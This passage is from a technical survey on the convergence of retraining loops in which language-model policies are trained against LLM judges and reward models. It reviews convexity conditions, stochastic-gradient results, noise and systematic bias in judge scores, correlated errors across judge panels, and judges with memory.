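Mandal and colleagues also work with distributions, and their quadratic penalty on occupancy measures adds curvature in every direction. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* gives another reason to use occupancy measures. Expected reward is non-convex in the policy under the usual parametrisations, so the standard fixed-point arguments don't guarantee that a stable policy exists. They do work for occupancy measures, because the set of reachable measures is convex.

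This approach needs a table with one entry for every state and action. The paper replaces the table with D features per entry and assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in them. The penalty becomes

(λ/2) ‖Σ d(s, a) φ(s, a)‖²,

where φ(s, a) is the list of features. It penalises only the policy's average features, and the objective is no longer strongly concave.

For example, let answers A, B and C have the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½). A policy that writes A half the time and B half the time has the same average features as one that always writes C. Every linear reward gives the two policies the same score, and the penalty is also the same for both, so retraining can return either. But an adaptive judge might respond to them differently. For instance, a developer who rewrites the rubric when the outputs lack variety would do so only for the policy that always writes C.

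The paper excludes such cases by assuming that, for some ν > 0, the squared distance between the average features of any two valid occupancy measures is at least ν times the squared distance between the measures themselves. In the example, ν is 0. Under this assumption, if transitions don't change with the policy, retraining converges when λ is above 3.125 ε_w/√ν, where ε_w is the sensitivity of the reward's feature weights. Unlike the earlier bound on λ, this one has no factor that grows with the number of states.

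The assumption is very hard to satisfy for a policy that writes single answers. With S prompts and A possible answers to each, the differences between policies span S(A − 1) dimensions, so ν can be positive only if there are at least that many features. For 100 prompts with 1,000 possible answers each, that means 99,900 features, almost as many as the 100,000 entries in the table they were meant to compress.

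### Convexity in the predictions

A reward model's loss is non-convex in its weights but often convex in its output. For the two-weight model, ½(ab − 1)² is an ordinary parabola in the product ab. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* builds a convergence theorem on this observation. The data depend on the model only through its predictions f(x), so D(θ) becomes D(f). Let ‖f − f′‖² be the average squared difference between two models' predictions on the data as they were before any deployment. The theorem has four conditions:

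- The loss is strongly convex in the prediction, with curvature at least γ.
- The slope of the loss with respect to the prediction is never larger than M.
- The data respond smoothly to predictions, in the sense that χ²(D(f′), D(f)) ≤ ε‖f − f′‖². The χ² divergence between two distributions is the sum of (P′(z) − P(z))²/P(z) over all data points z.
- ‖f − f′‖² is at most C times the same average taken on the data from any deployed model.

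Suppose also that the average of any two available prediction functions is available too. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance between two models' predictions by at most

√(Cε) · M/γ,

and the predictions converge to a unique stable function if this is below 1. The weights may still differ from one run to the next.

The proof follows the one for Theorem 3.5 up to the step that bounds how much the change in data can change the gradient. Instead of smoothness β and the Wasserstein distance, this step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which gives a bound of M times the square root of the χ² divergence. The loss therefore needs a bounded slope but no particular smoothness in the data.

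The χ² divergence is a stricter measure than the Wasserstein-1 distance because it is infinite whenever the new distribution contains something that had probability 0 under the old one. The paper shows by counterexample that the stricter measure is necessary. The prediction function in the counterexample is so steep that tiny movements in the data change the predictions a lot, and retraining alternates between two models forever, however small the Wasserstein sensitivity ε is.

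Representing the average of two networks' predictions usually requires a larger network, so the assumption about averages fails as well. For squared error, the paper has a weaker result that applies in this case. If the network can approximate the best prediction function to within an error e, and 2√(Cε)M/γ is below 1, retraining reaches a neighbourhood, of size proportional to e, around the stable function.

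### Whether a judge meets the prediction condition

The theorem fits a loop in which the reward model is the deployed model and the policy responds to its scores. It doesn't fit a loop in which the policy is the deployed model, because the expected score is linear in the policy's probabilities and so isn't strongly convex.

Suppose the policy is optimal under a KL penalty with coefficient τ, and retraining changes each answer's score by a small amount h(y). The new policy's probabilities are then the old ones multiplied by exp(h(y)/τ) and rescaled to sum to 1. For small changes, the χ² divergence between the two policies is approximately the variance of h under the old policy, divided by τ². The policy's response is therefore smooth, with an ε of at least 1/τ², and ε is finite for scores between 0 and 1.

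The constant C can be very large in this setting, because an answer's probability can fall below its reference level by a factor of up to exp(1/τ), which is about 22,000 at τ = 0.1. The contraction factor would then include √C, which could be as large as 148. Khorsandi and colleagues instead measure the difference in predictions on the deployed model's own data, which removes C from the rate and leaves √ε · M/γ. They also prove that the threshold of 1 is tight, meaning that for some problems retraining fails to converge when the factor is above 1.

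Under their version, τ must be greater than M/γ. If a judge labels each answer with a score between 0 and 1 and the reward model learns by squared error, M and γ are both 1, so τ must be above 1. An answer that leads another by the full range of the scale then rises from 50% to at most 73%. The Bradley–Terry loss requires a larger τ because it flattens as the lead between two answers grows. For leads of up to one point, γ is 0.197 and M is 0.731, so τ must be above 3.7, and the same answer rises to at most 57%. Theorem 3.5 led to a similar trade-off, but this version allows the loss to be non-convex in the weights.

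Whether the labels meet the condition depends on the judge:

- A frozen judge adds nothing to the χ² divergence, just as it added nothing to total variation.
- A deterministic judge that adapts makes the divergence infinite. If the score for some answer changes from 0.80 to 0.81, the new data contain a pair that was impossible before. The Wasserstein distance would register a shift of 0.01.
- An adaptive judge with some randomness can pass. If it gave an answer 3 or 4 points with equal probability and now gives 4 points 52% of the time, the divergence for that answer is 0.0016.

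The two-weight loop also fails the condition, because its data sit at a single point that moves, and yet it settles.

*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* illustrates the theorem with a procedure called resample-if-rejected. The model rejects each person's submission with some probability, and anyone rejected submits a new random draw. A policy that gets a second attempt whenever the reward model rejects its answer would behave the same way. The rejection probability is the model's prediction plus a floor q. The theorem guarantees convergence for q above 0.5, or above 0.67 for neural networks, so the model must reject at least half of all submissions for the guarantee to hold.

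The paper tested this with a small network on credit records. Retraining converged at q = 0.7 and 0.9, as the theory predicts. At q = 0.9, however, the model rejects 90% to 100% of applicants regardless of its predictions, so it hardly affects the data.

### Stochastic gradient descent without convexity

Other results do not assume convexity, but they show convergence only to a weaker kind of endpoint. Finding the usual endpoint, a stable point, may be intractable in general. Xie, Zhu and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that this problem is PPAD-complete even for Lipschitz losses, and no efficient algorithm is known for PPAD-complete problems.

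Li and Wai (2024), in *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss*, define a δ-stationary performatively stable point as a model θ for which

‖average of ∇ℓ(z; θ) over z from D(θ)‖² ≤ δ.

At such a point, the average gradient on the model's own data is almost zero. If δ is 0, gradient descent on those data does not move the model.

They analyse the same one-sample steps as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, with a redeployment after each. They assume that the loss is smooth in the parameters and bounded below. They also assume that the variance of the gradient is at most σ₀² + σ₁² times the squared average gradient. The data may respond in either of two ways. One version uses the Wasserstein-1 distance and requires the loss to change by at most H per unit of change in the data. The other uses total variation distance and requires the loss to stay between −H/2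 and H/2. After T steps of size 1/√T, the expected squared gradient at a randomly chosen step is at most

(a constant)/√T + 4Hε(σ₀ + (1 + σ₁²)Hε).

The first term vanishes with more training, but the second remains. Unlike the contraction theorems, this result does not require ε to stay below a threshold. A larger ε increases the second term.

The floor is easiest to derive without noise. Let g be the average gradient. A step of size a lowers the loss on the current data by at least (a/2)‖g‖². The step has length a‖g‖, and the data's response to it can raise the loss by up to Hε · a‖g‖. The loss is certain to fall only while ‖g‖ exceeds 2Hε, which gives a floor of 4H²ε² for the squared gradient. Noise raises the floor because it moves the model, and therefore the data, even when the average gradient is zero.

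For a policy and an adaptive judge, one can treat the rubric as the data point and the negative expected score as the loss. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so subtracting ½ from each gives H = 1 in the total variation version. Suppose the judge follows the 80% rule, the rubric resets after each batch of ten outputs, and the policy is the earlier one with two outputs at temperature 1. The probability of a rewrite then changes by at most 0.49 per unit of θ, so ε is 0.49 and the floor is 0.96. But the squared gradient of this policy's expected score cannot exceed 1/16, so every policy is already inside the neighbourhood and the theorem, though it holds, guarantees nothing. The floor drops below 1/16 only if ε is below 1/8.

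The total variation version suits a judge that switches at random between a few rubrics. The Wasserstein-1 version is a better fit when developers blend two rubrics with a weight that depends on an exactly known pass rate. Two nearby policies then face slightly different weights, and the distributions concentrated on those weights are a small Wasserstein-1 distance apart, although their total variation distance is 1.

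Li and Wai ran simulations with a non-convex loss for a million steps. The squared gradient fell quickly and then levelled off, at a higher level when the data responded more strongly, as the bound suggests. But when they trained a network with 3,421 parameters to detect spam, the final level hardly depended on how strongly the spammers responded.

If the model takes K steps between deployments, the noise term vanishes as K grows and the floor approaches 16H²ε², provided the gradients are bounded. Li and Wai divide the step size by K, so taking more steps doesn't move the model further between deployments. In the earlier example of headings, too many steps between judge revisions made the loop diverge because the step size stayed at 0.1.

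Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SPRINT-SVRG*, remove the assumption about variance. Their algorithm periodically computes the exact gradient over the whole population and saves it with the current model as a snapshot. At each later step, it draws one member of the population and computes

(gradient at the current model) − (gradient at the snapshot model) + (saved exact gradient).

The first two terms use the same data point, so most of their noise cancels while the model stays near the snapshot. The squared gradient then approaches its floor in proportion to 1/T instead of 1/√T, and the floor is of order ε² + ε⁴ regardless of the variance. Li and Wai's floor is also of order ε² when gradients are exact, so the method reduces the error from noise but not the error from the data's response to the model. In experiments with credit records and images, the algorithm converged faster and more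 steadily than plain stochastic gradient descent.

The method relies on a finite population in which each member gives one fixed observation for each model. A fixed set of training prompts is finite, but the same policy can answer a prompt differently each time, and a judge can score the same answer differently. For infinite populations, Xie and colleagues propose larger samples, which reintroduce an assumption about variance or require increasing work per snapshot.

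### How much weaker a stationary point is

A stable model minimises the loss on the data its deployment produces. A stationary model only has a zero gradient on that data, so it could also be at a poor local minimum, a saddle point or a maximum. If the loss is convex, the two definitions are equivalent.

The two-weight model has a stationary point at a = b = 0 that isn't stable. The gradient there is zero whatever the target is. If the target is 0.5 + 0.5ab, the data at that point equal 0.5, so repeated full retraining would move the output to 0.5, then 0.75, and on towards 1. Gradient descent that starts exactly at (0, 0) never leaves. Random noise would usually move it off this saddle point, but not out of a deep local minimum.

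A small gradient can also mean that a policy has stopped exploring. In the earlier example with two answers, the gradient is p(1 − p) when the better answer scores 1 and the other 0. A policy that gives the better answer 0.1% of the time has a gradient of about 0.001, so it counts as stationary at δ = 10⁻⁶, though it is almost as bad as possible. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that if the reward model barely separates the outputs that the policy is likely to write, the gradient is small and stays small. The time needed to raise the expected score by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the variance of the scores to the power −1/3. Cutting that variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold, even if the reward model ranks every pair of outputs correctly.

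A guarantee about the gradient also doesn't require the model to stop moving. Li and Wai note that the average gradient on a model's own data need not be the gradient of any single function, so there may be no quantity that training steadily lowers. The earlier loop, in which a policy and its judge move in a circle, is an example. The squared gradient there equals the squared distance from the centre and never shrinks.

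| Result | What must be curved | How the data must respond | What training reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perdomo and colleagues | Loss in the weights | Lipschitz in Wasserstein-1, with ρ < 1 | The unique stable model |
| *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* | Penalty on average features, with ν > 0 | Lipschitz in the occupancy measure, with λ large enough | A stable occupancy measure |
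| *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* | Loss in the predictions | Lipschitz in χ² divergence, with √(Cε)M/γ < 1 | Stable predictions, or a neighbourhood of them |
| Li and Wai | Nothing | Lipschitz in Wasserstein-1 or total variation, with any ε | A neighbourhood of a stationary point |
| Xie and colleagues | Nothing | Lipschitz in Wasserstein-1, with any ε | A neighbourhood that doesn't depend on gradient noise |

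### Reward-model theory that still assumes convexity

Recent theory about iterated reward-model training still assumes strong convexity in the weights. Gauthier and colleagues require the reward model's loss to be strongly convex in its weights φ for every policy, with its minimum inside the allowed region. They need this so that each policy leads to exactly one reward model, which changes smoothly with the policy. Their formula for that change also divides by the curvature.

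The assumption is reasonable for a linear head, the last layer of a network whose other layers stay frozen. The score is then linear in φ, and both squared error and the Bradley–Terry loss are convex in it. Their theory also allows an L2 penalty, (μ/2)‖φ‖², which raises the curvature to at least μ in every direction. Their language-model experiment trains only the head of the reward model. They say they did this to save compute, but it also brings the experiment closer to the theory.

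Without the penalty, training even a linear head can fail to meet the convexity condition. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between scores, so it is flat in the direction that adds a constant to every score. In the other directions, its curvature depends on how much the features of the compared answers differ, so the curvature shrinks if the policy's answers become more alike. The penalty keeps γ above a fixed level for every policy.

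A penalty strong enough to matter also distorts the scores. Suppose one answer in each pair has a feature the other lacks, and the labeller prefers that answer 73% of the time. With no penalty, the head correctly learns to score it one point higher. The gap shrinks to 0.68 points with μ = 0.1 and to 0.18 points with μ = 1. A gap of 0.18 points corresponds to a preference of only 55%.

Freezing the other layers also limits the head to learning preferences that are linear in the frozen features. In the earlier example about answer length, the straight-line reward model had a strongly convex loss, but its loop still diverged at τ = 0.05.

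This justification no longer applies once training also changes the hidden layers. Gauthier and colleagues checked the assumption in a simulation whose reward model was a small neural network. They computed the curvature at 81 points during training, and the lowest value was negative at every point, reaching −10.2. An L2 penalty would need a coefficient above 10.2 to offset this, and their weight decay, which plays a similar role, was 0.001. The practical version of their correction doesn't divide by the curvature, and it pointed in nearly the same direction as the exact version at most of these points. This supports the correction in that simulation but doesn't establish that the reward model is unique, as the theory requires. They list as a limitation that the assumption fails for large neural reward models.

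## Random noise and systematic error in judge scores

The curvature conditions describe the average training update. A real update uses a limited number of outputs, and the judge might have scored any of them differently on another call. Stochastic approximation requires the resulting deviations from the average to have bounded variance and, given the past, a mean of zero. The zero-mean requirement excludes errors that carry over from one step to the next, because they are partly predictable from the past.

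### The size of the noise

A score between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so the scores meet the variance condition. But the update multiplies each score by the gradient of the output's log-probability, so that gradient must be bounded too.

For a policy with two possible answers and log-odds z, the factor is 1 − p when the policy writes the first answer and −p when it writes the second, where p is the first answer's probability. Its average square is p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. With more answers, the factor is the gradient with respect to the logits, and its length is at most √2. Longer texts add up many such factors. Over 500 two-way choices that share one parameter, the sum could reach 500, but its average square is at most 125 because each factor averages zero given the earlier choices. In a neural network, the bound also depends on how fast the logits change with the weights,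 so it holds only while the weights stay within a bounded region.

The penalised objective in the previous section was concave in p but not in z, whereas the noise is easier to control in z. With p as the parameter, the average square of the factor is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is about 1,000 at p = 0.001 and grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1. The concave form therefore violates the variance condition unless p stays away from 0 and 1.

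The judge's share of the total noise depends on the training algorithm. Suppose two equally likely answers have average scores of 0.9 and 0.7, and the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. If z is the log-odds of the first answer, the estimated gradient for z averages 0.45 when the model gives the first answer and −0.35 when it gives the second. The choice of answer creates a standard deviation of 0.4, and the judge adds only 0.1. If the algorithm subtracts the average score of 0.8, both answers give an average of 0.05. The judge's 0.1 is then the only noise left, and it is twice as large as the true gradient.

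### Errors that do not average out

Write the judge's score for an output y as

s(y) = q(y) + b(y) + e,

where q is the quality that people would assign, b is the judge's average error on that output, and e is the part that differs from call to call. Suppose e has a standard deviation of 0.2 and b is 0.1. Averaging n calls divides the noise by √n and leaves the bias as it was.

| Calls averaged | Noise | Bias | Typical total error |
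|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.1 | 0.224 |
| 4 | 0.100 | 0.1 | 0.141 |
| 16 | 0.050 | 0.1 | 0.112 |
| 64 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.103 |

Going from 16 calls to 64 quadruples the cost and lowers the typical error by only 8%.

A judge's bias towards long answers does harm in training, while a bias that is the same for every output does not. Suppose a short answer has a quality of 0.65 and a long one 0.60, and the judge overrates long answers by 0.1. With a KL penalty of τ = 0.1 and a reference model that writes each answer half the time, the best policy for the true qualities writes the long answer 38% of the time, but training against the judge raises this to 62%. Compared with the reference model, the policy trained against the judge has a higher average score (0.681 instead of 0.675) but a lower average quality (0.619 instead of 0.625).

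A systematic error in judge scores counts as part of the average update, not as noise. The loop can therefore still settle, but at a policy that reflects the judge's bias.

Noise can become bias if developers apply a cut-off to noisy scores. Suppose an output has a quality of 0.6, the judge is unbiased with normally distributed noise (standard deviation 0.2), and the policy earns a reward of 1 for any score above 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The output passes on 31% of calls, so averaging the rewards from 16 calls still gives about 0.31. If developers average the 16 scores before applying the cut-off, the output passes 2% of the time.

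Some systematic biases can be turned into random noise. If a judge favours whichever answer comes first, shuffling the order on every call makes the advantage random, and averaging removes it. On a set of adversarial comparisons, Yang and colleagues found that reversing the order changed 32% of their smallest Qwen3 judge's verdicts and 12–15% of the MiniMax judges' verdicts. When they padded answers with a harmless generic string, their measure of the resulting bias was 0.55 for the smallest judge and about 0.13 for MiniMax. Shuffling can't remove a preference for length, because an answer's length is the same in either position.

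Xie and Alanwar found both kinds of error in judges that score several items in one prompt. For models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, reordering a batch nine times and voting left more than half of the decision changes caused by batching in place. Even the majority of 15 independent batches did not restore the verdicts the models gave when judging each item alone.

A frozen judge's average bias can also grow while its error on each output stays the same. In the example with long answers, the average overrating rises from 0.05 to 0.062 as the policy writes more of them. Dietz's position paper *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, which contains no measurements, argues that this is a general risk when a judge and the system it scores share a model family, prompts or training signals, because the score then increasingly reflects what they share.

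### How often judges disagree with themselves

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran each of three open models three times on identical prompts. When the models compared chatbot conversations, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, ranged from 0.27 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.56 for Qwen3 32B.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, chose 29 pairs of answers of similar quality and had two OpenAI models judge each pair 50 times. The study measured the flip rate, the share of runs that differ from the judge's own majority verdict. Each judge had a median flip rate of 4–6% across questions, but a rate above 20% on eight of the 29.

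In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times at temperature 0 through Google's cloud platform. Ayyagari defines the flip rate as the share of pairs of runs that disagree, which gives higher numbers than Yagubyan's definition. A judge that returns its minority verdict in 10% of runs has a flip rate of 10% by Yagubyan's definition and 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% by Ayyagari's.

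| Study | Judge | Temperature | Result on identical inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Qwen3 32B | Sampling on | Same verdict in all three runs on 61% of items |
| Yagubyan | GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 13.3% of runs differ from the majority |
| Yagubyan | GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 2.8% |
| Yagubyan | GPT-4.1-mini | 1 | 13.9% |
| Yagubyan | GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 7.9% |
| Ayyagari | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 4.9% of pairs of runs disagree |
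| Ayyagari | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 5.2% |
| Ayyagari | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0.13% |

Ayyagari's rate gives the variance in the noise condition. If verdicts are scored 0 or 1 and ties are ignored, the probability that two runs disagree is exactly twice the variance. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.16 overall. On the roughly 12% of items where its verdict ever changed, pairs of runs disagreed about 40% of the time, which gives a standard deviation of 0.45, close to the maximum of 0.5. Much of a policy's training signal may come from comparisons this close.

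Averaging removes most of this noise. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the same top one, three and five models in all ten runs, although the two Sonnet judges changed their top three or top five in about half of the pairs of runs. Differences between judges remained after averaging. On the same benchmark, Gemini and the Sonnet judges ranked 18–29% of pairs of models in opposite orders, although Ayyagari cautions that answers cut off by a length limit affected these figures.

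The consistency of verdicts depends as much on the task as on the judge. When Bellibatlu and colleagues repeated their prompts, DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same verdict on about 90% of factuality items but only 63–67% of coherence ratings.

Setting the temperature to 0 reduces noise, but it can add bias. A judge that would approve an output on 60% of sampled calls approves it every time at temperature 0, so the average reward rises from 0.6 to 1. Haldar and Hockenmaier compared judging with and without sampling on summaries that people had labelled as accurate or not. Qwen3's balanced accuracy was 79.2% without sampling, 79.4% for a single sampled run and 80.6% for the majority of three sampled runs. The ordering was the same for the other two models. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), two measures of contradictions in a judge's preferences barely changed between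 temperatures of 0.1 and 0.9, which suggests that sampling did not cause most of the contradictions.

Yagubyan found that a majority of 11 votes matched the 50-run majority 95% of the time on average. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), averaging five scores from Gemini 2.5 Pro raised a reliability coefficient from 0.75 to 0.94. The 0.94 follows from the 0.75 by a formula that assumes independent errors, so it isn't separate evidence that averaging works.

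Neither result measures accuracy. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compares two small judges that rated each response three times. Llama 3 8B gave the same rating 97.3% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B did so 92.3% of the time, but Llama's ratings agreed less with people's. On mathematics, the correlation with human ratings was 0.03 for Llama and 0.51 for Qwen.

### Why temperature 0 is not deterministic

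At temperature 0 (greedy decoding), identical inputs should give identical outputs, but sometimes they don't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of these differences to server load. A server processes several requests together, and how many it processes at once affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round after each addition, a different order can give a slightly different total. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text may then diverge. In 1,000 runs of one prompt, a large Qwen3 model wrote 80 different texts, which all shared the same first 102 tokens. With code that fixes the order of additions, all 1,000 texts were the same.

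*Exact on Paper* (Rane, 2026) measured how often such differences change a grade. It tested a 4-billion-parameter model on 3,380 benchmark questions, so it shows the effect of serving but not the error rate of a judge. Restarting the server changed 25% of the texts but only 1.4% of the grades, and reordering the requests changed 1.7% of the grades. Fixed-order code eliminated both effects but ran about 4% slower. Grades changed most often on long mathematical derivations, so the scores of a judge that reasons at length first are probably more likely to change.

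Storing the model's intermediate results at lower precision changed 3.4% of grades, and 3.9% with fixed-order code. In one comparison, 63 answers became right and 61 became wrong, so average accuracy hardly changed. With fixed-order code, however, the same change recurs on every call, so for an individual output it is a bias that repeated calls don't remove.

In *Dating the Model* (2026), changing the graphics processor, batch size or numerical precision varied Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a multiple-choice test by 0.5–0.6% of its average. Changing only the date in the system prompt varied it by 0.8%. If a judge's prompt included the current date, the advancing date would be a gradual outside change, and there would be no reason to expect its effect on scores to average zero.

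*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) notes that several providers may serve the same model name at different precisions, and that an aggregating service can switch between them silently. The study therefore fixes the provider, disables automatic switching and records which provider answered each call. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which trains a model to write weather reports, averages three complete scoring passes because its judges can score the same reports differently even at temperature 0.

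### Panels of judges share their mistakes

Developers sometimes combine several judges in the hope that their errors cancel. If n judges have errors of equal variance v, and any two errors have correlation ψ, the variance of the average error is v(1 + (n − 1)ψ)/n. The panel is therefore worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ψ)

independent judges, which is always less than 1/ψ for positive ψ.

Averaging repeated calls to one judge reduces the random noise in its scores but not its systematic errors. Suppose a judge overrates half of the outputs by 0.1 and underrates the other half by 0.1, and each call adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The systematic errors have a variance of 0.01 and the noise has a variance of 0.04, so the errors of two calls on the same output have a correlation of 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. Averaging sixteen calls therefore reduces the error variance only as much as averaging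 16/(1 + 15 × 0.2) = 4 calls with independent errors would, and no number of calls can reduce it more than five such calls would.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared models from seven families with the majority view of 100 human annotators. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) used pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. Yang and colleagues sampled the same judge repeatedly.

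| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six frontier and five open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Yang and colleagues: samples of one Qwen3 judge | 5 | 0.94–0.97 | 1.0 |

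Kohli's nine judges were all wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, this would happen on fewer than one item. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Standard ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve, even with access to the correct answers.

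A more independent panel isn't always more accurate, because the formula doesn't account for how often each judge errs. The mixed panel of 11 judges was right on 91.5% of pairs, while the three frontier models alone were right on 93.3%. Hossain and colleagues also found that frontier judges from different companies shared about as many errors as judges from the same company. They didn't identify the cause, but training open judges with Group Relative Policy Optimization slightly lowered their correlation, from 0.17 to 0.15.

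For a policy in training, the errors that a panel shares are part of the reward, just like one judge's bias.

### Judges that remember

The classical analysis, including that of Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, assumes that each training step receives a fresh, independent sample from D(θ). A judge with memory breaks this assumption. Suppose its error carries over from step to step:

new error = 0.9 × old error + fresh noise.

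After an error of 0.1, the expected next error is 0.09, so the noise doesn't have a mean of zero given the past. It still averages to zero in the long run, but slowly. The average of 1,900 such scores is only as precise as the average of 100 independent ones.

*State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation* (Li and Wai, 2021) covers such cases. One of its examples is a loan applicant who needs months to build a credit history after a bank changes its model. The next data point depends on the current one as well as on the deployed model. If the model stayed fixed, the data would settle into the distribution D(θ). For a judge, the data point would include the contents of its memory.

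They keep strong convexity, smoothness and the sensitivity ε, and replace the requirement of independent samples with these assumptions:

- **Forgetting.** With the policy held fixed, the expected future errors from any starting point must add up to a finite total. In the example, an error of 0.1 leads to a total of 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + …, which is 1. If the carry-over were 0.99, the total would be 10, and if errors never faded it would be infinite.
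- **Smooth transitions.** A small change in the policy may change the expected future errors only in proportion.
- **A limit on every sample.** The gradient at any data point may differ from its average by at most σ(1 + the distance to the stable point). The classical condition limits only the average squared gradient, so this part is stricter.

Let F(z) be the total expected error from state z onwards, and PF(z) the expected value of F one step later. The error at z is then F(z) − PF(z), a relation known as the Poisson equation. In the example, F is 10 times the current error and PF is 9 times it. When the data move from z to z′, the new error splits into two parts:

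[F(z′) − PF(z)] + [PF(z) − PF(z′)].

The first bracket has a mean of zero given the past, so it behaves like classical noise. The second nearly cancels over many steps because each step subtracts the term that the next step adds. The cancellation is inexact because the policy moves and the step size shrinks, but the assumption of smooth transitions limits the remainder.

If ρ is below 1 and step sizes shrink like 1/k, the expected squared distance to the stable point after k steps also shrinks like 1/k, as it does with independent samples. The constant is larger when the influence of the judge's earlier states fades slowly. In Li and Wai's simulations of loan applicants, training still converged when the applicants adapted gradually, but it took longer. Without strong convexity, Li and Wai prove only that training gets within some error of a stationary point, and that error depends on how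 strongly the model affects the data.

This theorem uses the long-run sensitivity, measured after the judge has fully adapted. Suppose a judge's preferred amount of headings moves a tenth of the way towards 0.2 + 1.2θ at each step. One step after the policy changes, the preferred amount has shifted by 0.12 per unit change in θ. After ten steps the shift is 0.78, which looks safe when β and γ are 1. In the long run it is 1.2, and the loop diverges.

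Whether past outputs keep affecting a judge's scores depends on how the judge stores its history. If its prompt contains only the last 20 scored outputs, older ones drop out. But if past outputs add permanent criteria to its rubric, their effect may never fade, and then no single D(θ) describes the judge.

Developers can test this by freezing the policy, feeding the same stream of outputs to two copies of the judge, one with its current memory and one with an empty memory, and tracking the gap between their average scores. If the gap shrinks to the level of the judge's noise, the time it takes to do so is how long to wait before measuring ε. If the gap levels off above the noise, the early history has a lasting effect and Li and Wai's theorem doesn't apply.

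## Guarantees that do not need a smooth response

Theorem 3.5 does not cover a judge whose rubric jumps at a threshold, because such a judge has no finite sensitivity ε. It also does not cover a judge that responds smoothly but so strongly that ρ exceeds 1. Other theorems cover these cases, but they guarantee something weaker than a single model that retraining leaves unchanged.

### Finding a stable model when ρ exceeds 1

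When ρ is above 1 but the response is Lipschitz, a stable model still exists under the mild conditions given earlier. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but nobody knows a fast general method for finding it. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game where no player gains by changing only their own. "Complete" means that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class.

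The proof turns an arbitrary fixed-point problem into a retraining loop. Let T be a Lipschitz map from a closed, bounded and convex region to itself. Such a map always has a fixed point, which can be very hard to find. Suppose that deploying θ puts the data at

z = (1 − η)θ + ηT(θ)

for some small η, and that the loss is ½‖θ − z‖², as in the one-line example. Retraining moves the model to z, which equals θ exactly when T(θ) = θ, so anyone who finds the stable model has found the fixed point. If T changes by at most K per unit of θ, then ρ is at most 1 + ηK, which a small η brings as close to 1 as one likes. In exchange, one has to find the stable model more precisely, because the loop covers only a fraction η of the distance to T(θ).

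The problem stays hard even if the data respond linearly and every parameter lies between 0 and 1. At ρ = 1.1, finding a stable model to within a tolerance of about 0.0015 is PPAD-hard. Anagnostides and colleagues also consider methods that can only deploy a model and observe what retraining returns. The number of rounds these methods need grows exponentially with the number of parameters. A fast method exists if ρ exceeds 1 by only an amount on the order of the fourth power of the tolerance.

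These are worst cases, and a strong response can be easy to handle if its form is simple. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* covers data that respond linearly to the model, with no bounds on the parameters. With z = 0.2 + 1.2θ, θ grows without limit under plain retraining. An L2 penalty that divides each retrained θ by 1.5 changes the update to 0.133 + 0.8θ, and θ then converges to 0.667.

The penalty shifts the point where retraining settles, but two rounds are enough to calculate the original stable point. Starting from 0, the two rounds give models of 0.133 and 0.24, so the second step is 0.8 times the first. The response therefore has slope 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, and the original stable point is 0.2/(1 − 1.2) = −1. This calculation doesn't work for a rubric that jumps.

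### Low regret makes a mixture stable

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* avoids both obstacles by choosing at random among several models. Suppose a developer has deployed the models θ₁ to θ_T in turn. The mixture picks one of them, each with probability 1/T, and the data then come from the model it picked. Its stability gap is

average loss of each θₜ on D(θₜ) − lowest average loss of any single model θ′ on those same data.

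If the gap is 0, the mixture is stable, and no single model trained on all the data it produces would do better.

Regret makes the same comparison on the data that the learner actually saw. In round t, the learner deploys θₜ and then receives a data point zₜ. After T rounds,

Regret = Σ ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − min over θ′ of Σ ℓ(zₜ; θ′).

An algorithm has low regret if this total grows more slowly than T for every possible sequence of data, even one from an opponent who picks each zₜ after seeing θₜ. The theorem requires a bounded loss and allows any distribution map. On average over the samples, no single model beats the mixture by more than Regret/T.

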